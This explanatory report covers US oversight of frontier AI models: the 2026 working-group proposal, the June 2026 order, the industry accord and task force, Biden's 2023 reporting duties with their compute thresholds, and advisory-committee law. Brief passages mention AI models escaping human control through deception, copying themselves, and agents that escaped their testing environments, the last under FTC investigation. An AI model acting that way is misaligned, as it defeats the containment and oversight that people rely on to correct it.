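# Industry-government working groups on frontier AI oversight, and how they compare with regulation and the 2023 US executive order

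## What a working group is, and how the idea arose in 2026

Officials who have to oversee a new technology usually know less about it than the companies that build it. One common answer is a working group, in which company representatives and officials work out together how the oversight should run. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering such a group for new AI models. The newspaper called this a stark reversal, because President Donald Trump had until then promoted AI and opposed most rules for it. Over the next seven months his administration wrote a voluntary scheme for testing models, signed an accord with six companies and set up a federal task force. None of these is quite the group the Times had described, though the terms are easy to confuse.

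### The terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list changes whenever a developer releases something better. Since June 2026, US policy has also had a narrower category, covered frontier models, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's signals-intelligence agency) designates because of their abilities in computer attack and defence.

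Formal regulation covers statutes, which are laws that a legislature passes, and agency rules, which government agencies issue under powers that statutes give them. Companies must obey agency rules much as they must obey statutes, and they face penalties for breaking either.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, a later president can cancel it, and the order can put duties on private companies only where a statute already allows that. President Joe Biden issued the order on AI safety testing on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

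A voluntary agreement is one that a company can legally decline. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI made one in the same week as the Times report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. They agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, early access to new models so its scientists could look for national security risks.

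A working group is a body in which company representatives and officials meet to advise on oversight, design it or carry it out. It cannot make law itself. Some groups have a charter and a fixed membership, and others are little more than a series of meetings.

### Four jobs

A working group can have four different jobs, and people who argue about such groups do not always mean the same one.

Advising is the lightest role a working group can have. Its members study a problem and make recommendations, which officials can ignore. Company members bring technical knowledge that the government lacks, as well as their employers' views on which rules would be tolerable.

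A group that designs procedures has more influence, because its members set out when a developer tells the government about a new model, how many days the testers get, who may see the results, and how the testers protect the developer's trade secrets. These details make up most of a voluntary scheme, since there is no statute to fill the gaps.

Sharing information means members tell one another what they have found. Timing matters a good deal with software flaws. Two teams that unknowingly search the same program waste effort, and attackers can exploit a flaw that becomes public before anyone has written a fix. A group with this job needs secure channels and some agreement about who is told what first. It does not need to judge whether a company has behaved well.

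Supervising conduct does require such a view, since someone has to check whether companies are doing what they promised and respond if they are not. Company membership is most awkward here because the members would be judging themselves or their competitors.

### The proposal of May 2026

The Times reported that an executive order still under discussion would create an AI working group of technology executives and government officials to examine possible oversight procedures. Its article, which The Indian Express carried, cited unnamed US officials and people with knowledge of the deliberations. The Times named no members, but White House officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans in meetings the week before, which made those three companies the obvious candidates.

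The plans under discussion included a formal government review process for new models. According to the Times, agencies would have carried out the reviews, and the working group would have helped to decide which agencies, since no single one is responsible for all of the federal government's cybersecurity. Some officials thought that the NSA, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, should oversee the reviews. The group might also have considered a role for CAISI. People in the industry said that the administration had sidelined the centre, even though a White House policy paper gave it a role in assessing the performance and reliability of AI systems. The proposed group would therefore have advised and helped to design procedures, and nothing in the report suggests that it would have supervised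 anyone.

People in the industry and the administration told the Times that a US review process could resemble one that Britain was developing, in which several government bodies are responsible for making sure that models meet certain safety standards. The Times gave no further detail on the British process, so readers can infer little from the comparison about how strict an American version would have been.

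Officials had not settled how much power the reviewers should have. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some members of the administration publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" before the first draft of an order appeared. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Under a similar scheme, known as preclearance, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it. According to the Times, other officials were pushing for a weaker scheme, in which government experts would get first access to a new model to study it, but the government could not block its release whatever they found.

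The companies disagreed about how the country should proceed. Some executives argued that too much oversight would slow American firms in their competition with China. Dean Ball, a former senior adviser on AI in the Trump administration, said the government faced a dilemma because the technology was moving very fast and few formal procedures existed, yet officials did not want to overregulate. A White House official called talk of any executive order "speculation". Events soon confirmed what the Times had reported about the executive order and about early government access without power to block a release, but not what it had reported about the working group.

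### The Mythos model

The change of policy began in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find vulnerabilities in software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Finding vulnerabilities is as useful to attackers as to defenders, because a criminal who discovers a flaw in a bank's systems before the bank repairs it can break in. Old flaws in widely used software are especially troublesome, because the same mistake may affect thousands of organisations at once.

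Anthropic warned that Mythos could bring a cybersecurity "reckoning" and declined to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the company had added another 150 organisations to the group by early June. O'Brien also reports that, soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting and warned them about the model.

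The claims about Mythos first came from its maker, which has a commercial interest in being known for powerful models. But officials plainly took them seriously. People with knowledge of the work told the Times that the NSA had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's software.

According to the Times, the White House wanted to avoid the political consequences of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, and the administration was also evaluating whether new models might offer capabilities useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. These two motives for oversight help explain why first access without a veto appealed to some officials. A government that wants to repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool, or to use the tool itself, needs to see the model early but does not necessarily need the power to stop its release.

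David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had led the push for deregulation, said in March that he was leaving the role. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in and told people outside the administration that they intended to take a larger role in AI policy. Public opinion made this somewhat easier politically. A Pew Research Center poll from the previous year had found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

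The administration was planning oversight in response to a model made by Anthropic, a company it was fighting in court. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over a $200 million contract and the military use of AI. In March the Pentagon cut off the government's use of Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued. In April Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss restoring the government's use of the technology, and both sides called the meeting productive.

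### From the abandoned draft to the task force

On May 19 the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on a White House text, according to a report in The Information that CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, relayed. Trump was due to sign the text on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full. The draft offered developers a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered frontier models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also ruled out any compulsory licence or preclearance. The working group of executives was already missing from the draft that reached Trump, so his refusal to sign it cannot explain why the group disappeared.

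Accounts differ on why Trump refused. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Gizmodo, citing Politico, gives two other explanations. One is that leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent lower-level colleagues. The other is that Sacks went to Trump the evening before and argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow innovation, and that a voluntary framework might eventually become compulsory. Lennett writes that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also lobbied against the draft overnight.

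Later events favour the explanations that concern the order's content. Trump met Bessent, Sacks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others on June 1 and signed a revised order the following day, without a ceremony. Sacks had accepted the new version after the review period was cut from 90 days to 30, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump signs executive order seeking oversight of AI models*, a reprint from the Times. The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, and both contain the same ban on compulsory licensing, word for word, so the bargaining seems to have been about the length of the review period.

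The order gave agencies 60 days to produce the framework, and a White House official said that they had finished it by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 the administration presented it to the industry at a White House meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia were among the companies there. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

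On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the accord, a one-page commitment to internal controls and outside checks, which Hindustan Times summarises in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. At the same event, Trump spoke of a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't name anyone or explain how it would operate.

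Five days later, on October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are also federal officials, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). On December 3, task force members met representatives of the six signatories to discuss how the companies would carry out the accord.

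### Which body took up which job

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not create the working group that the Times had said an executive order would create. It has no committee of executives, membership list or chair. Section 3 directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian agency for computer security), in consultation with several other offices, to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". The phrase does not specify which developers, how many, or whether they write the text or only comment on it.

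So agencies got the job of designing procedures, and companies had a supporting role whose size is hard to judge. tportal's Croatian article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* cites Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details of the framework ahead of the August 4 meeting. Both reports can be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the finished version. In that case they had much less influence over the result than seats in a joint working group would have given them. Design work could later also take place under the accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly and develop industry standards.

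Section 2 of the June order directed the Treasury to form a separate body for sharing information about software flaws, called a clearinghouse. AI companies can choose whether to work with the Treasury on it, and so can the utilities, banks and other businesses that run critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm any that are found and distribute fixes to those who need them. It is the most direct response to Mythos in this sequence, and here the order does provide for companies and officials to work together.

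The advisory role went to the task force, which has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks and standards for advanced models, among other subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The article lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. The groups the task force will consult include AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, whereas the May proposal would have made the executives members.

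No public body took on the supervision of conduct in full. The accord leaves most of it to the companies, through internal teams, auditors they hire and board committees, though the task force has begun to do a little of it from outside. At the December 3 meeting, the task force and the companies set deadlines of December 31, 2026, for internal teams and external auditors, and January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The meeting came closer than anything before it to the group that the Times had described in May, because it brought officials and company representatives together to discuss oversight. However, the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that misses a deadline will not have broken any law.

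## The 2023 executive order: compulsory reporting of safety tests

Three years before the accord, a few developers had a legal duty to report to the government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required them to provide information about their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests.

The reporting duty was a small part of the order. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The rules for developers, in the first half of section 4.2, take up about one of the 36 pages of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register.

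### Who had to report, and what

The 2023 order covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Such a model was trained on broad data, worked in a wide range of contexts and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against dangerous requests could still meet the definition, which seems sensible because users often find ways around such safeguards.

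The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from these companies "on an ongoing basis". The companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and held the model's weights, and how the weights were protected. The weights are the values of the model's parameters, and anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model without paying to train it.

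The companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and describe what they had done to improve those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until then, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model might copy itself.

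The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of machines linked to work on one task) to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they never trained a model. Officials would then know who had the equipment to build a frontier model, including companies that had not announced plans to do so.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have had to report foreign customers who used that power to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The legal authority for these rules came from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Agencies had proposed a draft rule by late January 2024, according to the law firm Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024).

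### The thresholds

A company cannot know before training how dangerous a model will be, so the definition alone would have been hard to apply. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions that companies could measure, and supplied temporary ones. Developers had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The order covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

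A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that set the threshold for models. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so it would probably take several weeks. A briefing by another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, gives the speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster needed about 50,000 of these chips to reach the threshold.

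Developers usually estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, from which a model learns. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that each token requires for each parameter. The model uses about two to make a prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to correct the model.

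Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10¹³). The total is 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2% above the threshold, so the company would have had to report. If it had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, although the two versions would probably be about equally capable.

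### Why the order counted computing power

The order used training computation as a rough proxy for danger because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Companies can also estimate the amount of computation before training starts, so officials can learn about a model while it is still being planned. Engineers can calculate it without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

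A high threshold also exempts small firms and most universities, which cannot afford training on this scale. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The bureau also said the model threshold was higher than all or virtually all models then in use, so the order applied mostly to models that did not exist yet. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose details of future large models.

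Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Such thresholds do have obvious weaknesses. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so more and more dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it part of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. What a model can do also depends partly on the tools its users give it and how long they let it work on a problem, neither of which counts as training. A threshold can also cover models that pose little danger, since a huge model may be good only at harmless things.

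The separate threshold for biology reflects the same difficulty. A model trained on DNA might be dangerous in one narrow way while using far less computation than general-purpose models, so the drafters needed a second threshold, and might have needed more over time. The order required Commerce to update the conditions regularly, but the rule BIS proposed in September 2024 kept the threshold for general models at 10²⁶.

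Under the June 2026 order, the NSA instead designates models by their cyber abilities. That criterion is closer to the concern, but someone has to find out what a model can do before the NSA can designate it. With a computing threshold, the duty to report can begin before the model exists.

### No power to stop a release

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies to give the government "information, reports, or records", but it gave no agency the power to approve a model, delay it or block its release. The order did not create government safety tests that models had to pass, though people sometimes remember it that way. If a company's own testers had found that a model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company would have had to tell the government, but section 4.2 would not have prevented it from releasing the model the next day.

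The order did not clearly require companies to run tests either. Before NIST issued its guidance, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on the listed dangers, so a company that had done none had no results to report. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, write that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act "to require AI model testing", which goes somewhat further than the text. (Ball is the former Trump adviser who described the government's dilemma in May 2026.)

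The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a thorough system for licensing the creation and release of frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The Defense Production Act could possibly substitute for part of such a system. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials, so the government could in theory reserve AI chips for companies that met its safety requirements. However, the institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks it unlikely, since no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

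Reports can be useful even without a government veto, as can early access to a model like Mythos. BIS said test results would help the government decide whether it needed to counteract a dangerous capability or make sure safeguards were in place. But the order left the company to decide what to do about its own model.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. The main provision was section 705, which lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act.

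Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law. A company able to train a frontier model could easily pay the fine, but its executives would probably take the threat of jail seriously.

In its proposed rule, BIS argued that the DPA allows the government to study whether American industry can supply what national defence needs. Makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products, it said, so the government needed to know how many companies could develop the most advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. On this reading, red-team results are evidence about the quality of a defence supply. BIS said the government also had to prepare defence companies for enemies who might use such models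 to make weapons.

Opponents argued that this stretched the DPA too far. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) describes a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the use of emergency powers, just before the first major deadlines under the order. At a House hearing in March 2024, the policy researcher Neil Chilson said the president had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. He warned that the government would monitor an entire industry for risks unrelated to production. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also argued that the order went beyond the text and history of the DPA.

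Two public arguments against the order were that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's author found both legally dubious. The first argument is especially weak against section 4.2, because the reporting duty did not restrict what companies could build or sell. It collected information, which section 705 of the DPA covers.

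The critics had a better case against the word "ongoing". BIS has mostly used section 705 for surveys that describe an industry at one moment, and before 2024 it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The Institute for Law & AI considers an indefinite reporting duty unusual by comparison, and thinks the aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raises troubling questions about executive overreach. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, objecting that using the section to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

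The DPA is also temporary. Congress renewed it in 2019 for six years, and Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) notes a later extension through September 2026. The power to demand information lasts two years longer than the act, but a permanent reporting system would still require Congress to renew the law every few years. Some critics hoped Congress would narrow the act when renewing it, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged lawmakers to consider targeted reforms before extending the president's powers again.

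No court settled the question. Nobody had sued by mid-2024, when the Institute for Law & AI assessed the dispute, and Trump revoked the order a few months later. The text of section 705 is broad enough that a single compulsory survey would probably have survived a challenge. It is less clear whether a duty to report every quarter for years would have survived, since BIS had never used the section that way. Compulsory access to the models themselves would be even harder to defend. Ball and Frazier argue that such access does not fit neatly under any of the DPA's powers, and that the part containing section 705 is a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act.

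### From the first survey to the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the DPA to compel developers to report vital information, especially safety-test results. The White House again counted the reporting among its achievements in a review of the order's first year.

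Outsiders have little evidence beyond such statements. The DPA bars officials from publishing what companies submit in confidence, unless the president decides that secrecy would itself harm national defence. Almost no model in use exceeded the reporting threshold even in September 2024, so the first reports probably dealt more with plans, security and computing clusters than with test results for finished models above the threshold. The public also cannot check whether officials used the reports. The order therefore shows that the government could make companies report, but not whether this made anyone safer, which limits its value as evidence in the debate over voluntary schemes.

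The order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a one-time survey did not provide. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to tell it every quarter whether they planned, in the next six months, to train a model above the threshold or acquire a large cluster. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to reply, 14 days to complete any unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

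BIS expected the work to take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. If 15 companies had shared it equally, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is a small direct cost for businesses of this size, so it cannot explain much of the opposition. The legal precedent and the sensitivity of the information seem more likely reasons. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

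The proposed rule also raised the network speed that defined a cluster from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so that a company could not avoid reporting by spreading linked machines over several buildings. The rule also specified that a cluster's speed should exclude sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic and doubles a chip's nominal speed. The H100's figure of 1,979 trillion operations includes sparsity, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of these chips to meet the threshold. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

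The proposed rule would also have given BIS more freedom to ask questions. It listed a fourth subject for reports, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. BIS presented this subject as a requirement of section 4.2, but the published order lists only training, weights and red-team results.

The public had until October 11 to comment on the proposed rule, which BIS does not appear to have finalized. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. The executive order behind it was revoked two months later.

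### Revocation, and what outlived it

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 orders and other presidential actions, including the 2023 order. The opening section accuses the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules. It gives no AI-specific reason for the revocation and does not mention safety tests, computing thresholds or the DPA.

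The revocation did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under the order. Trump told his domestic and economic policy directors to review all actions taken under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. A second order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31, assigned a review specific to AI to the president's advisers on science and national security and to the special adviser for AI and crypto, the post Sacks held.

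Some of the technical work survived. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* still lists NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. The order had called for such a guide, and NIST released it in July 2024. The wiki also lists CAISI, the successor to the Biden-era AI Safety Institute. In March 2025, Trump informed Congress that an older national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the 2023 order had amended, also remained in force.

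The compulsory reports did not continue in the same way, although section 705 did not change and another president could use it again. The order also set a precedent that Trump's own officials found useful. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make the company supply its technology on the government's terms. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant the act's power to compel contracts, which is far more coercive than the reporting duty that Republicans had called "overreach". Rozenshtein adds that it would be harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, because Biden had already applied it to AI developers.

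## Who takes part, and under what legal form

The 2023 order required companies to report, and it also led officials to set up bodies in which companies took part. Membership and legal form largely determine what such a body can do. Officials have public powers, such as opening an investigation, that company members lack. If people from outside government join as members, open-government law may require the body to meet in public and publish its records. Antitrust law applies to agreements among competitors even if an official is present.

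### Two earlier bodies

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024, with more than 200 member organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined, as did universities and civil society groups. NIST ran the consortium through its new AI Safety Institute and divided the technical work among five working groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (machine-generated text, images and sound), the evaluation of models' capabilities, red-teaming, and safety and security.

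Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory can work with outsiders. Members contributed research and comments to guidance that NIST issued under its own name, so it is hard to tell how much of the guidance came from them. The consortium had a great deal of expertise, but a group of 200 was poorly suited to discussing one company's unreleased model. The institute arranged to test such models through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

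In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The Commerce Department replaced the institute with CAISI that June, which ended the consortium in the form its members had joined.

The Department of Homeland Security set up the AI Safety and Security Board, as the 2023 executive order required, to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and the arms maker Northrop Grumman, as well as several civil rights leaders, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Meta and xAI had no seat.

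The board's main product was a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, that set out who should do what to keep AI in infrastructure safe. It included a recommendation that developers support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks, and separate advice for cloud providers and infrastructure operators. Two months later the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. It could do this by memo because no statute required the board to exist.

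### The task force

The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is a coalition of federal officials, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton chairs it, and the three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

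The White House did not publish the charter, but Politico and The Wall Street Journal obtained it. The members come from across the government, including the NSA and the health department, according to Politico as cited in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* by the Croatian news channel N1. The Journal, as cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, also lists Bessent and Wiles as members, while Politico says only that Wiles will be closely involved. Of the two outside participants, Rice will advise on national security and Sacks on technology.

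The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, which started its 120-day term, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The term therefore ends on February 12, 2027, unless Wiles extends it or transfers the work to another agency. A transfer could change more than an extension, since an established agency has staff and a budget and may have statutory powers.

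The charter requires the task force to recommend ways to prepare the government and the private sector for AI-related threats, in fields from banking and energy to farming and the water supply. The task force must also review how AI companies notify the government of security failures. Its report to Trump will also cover cybersecurity, civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation. However, the charter holds the companies ultimately responsible for the risks of their models, and officials told the Journal that industry would be the main vehicle for managing those risks.

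None of this lets the task force give a company orders. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the role would carry, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative, as Hindustan Times reports.

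The Super Intelligence Force cannot investigate companies itself, but its members have considerable powers in their own agencies, so a company that deals with the force is dealing with people who can investigate it. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate its civil and criminal AI cases and to act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

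At the October meeting, Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took on a system for companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

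Companies have no seats on the task force, though it consults them and meets with the signatories. Four industry representatives told Politico that the industry as a whole had not known about the task force before Trump announced it. Companies still have some influence over the results, since their leaders and the task force's chairs agreed on the December 3 deadlines, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

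Executives have a more formal role in the report that the task force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council will assess cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios co-chair the council, which can have up to 24 members. Trump's March appointments included Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison but not Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman, Fortune (2026) reported. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, counts 12 of the 13 current members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, though "significant" is a matter of judgement. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord and now sit on the council that will evaluate how well companies control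 their models.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly over concern that private interests were using advisory groups to influence officials out of public view. The act covers any committee, task force or similar group, whatever its name, that the president or an agency establishes or uses to get advice. Courts look for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, so an official who phones several executives for advice has not created a committee.

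A group that the act covers must file a charter before it meets. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. It must announce meetings in the Federal Register, let the public attend and submit statements, keep detailed minutes, and make its documents available. A federal official must approve the agenda and attend every meeting. The government can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must justify this in writing. A committee could therefore discuss an unrepaired software flaw in private and still meet the requirements for a charter, minutes and balanced membership.

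The act does not cover several kinds of group, including those made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials and those in which officials seek advice from each person individually. Suppose an agency invites six companies to discuss a draft testing procedure. The act probably does not apply if each company gives only its own opinion, but it probably does if the six negotiate a common text and present it as the group's recommendation.

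Groups whose work is mainly operational are also exempt from the 1972 act, because they carry out decisions instead of advising on them. Other exemptions come from specific statutes. The 2023 order, for example, based the Homeland Security board on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees.

The leading case on groups made up only of officials is *In re Cheney*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 2005. In 2001 President George W. Bush had set up a group of federal officials under Vice President Dick Cheney to write a national energy plan. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club sued, arguing that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The court ruled against the two organizations. It held that outsiders are members only if they have a vote on the group's decisions or, where the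 group works by consensus, a veto. They can attend meetings, speak and even persuade everyone present without becoming members.

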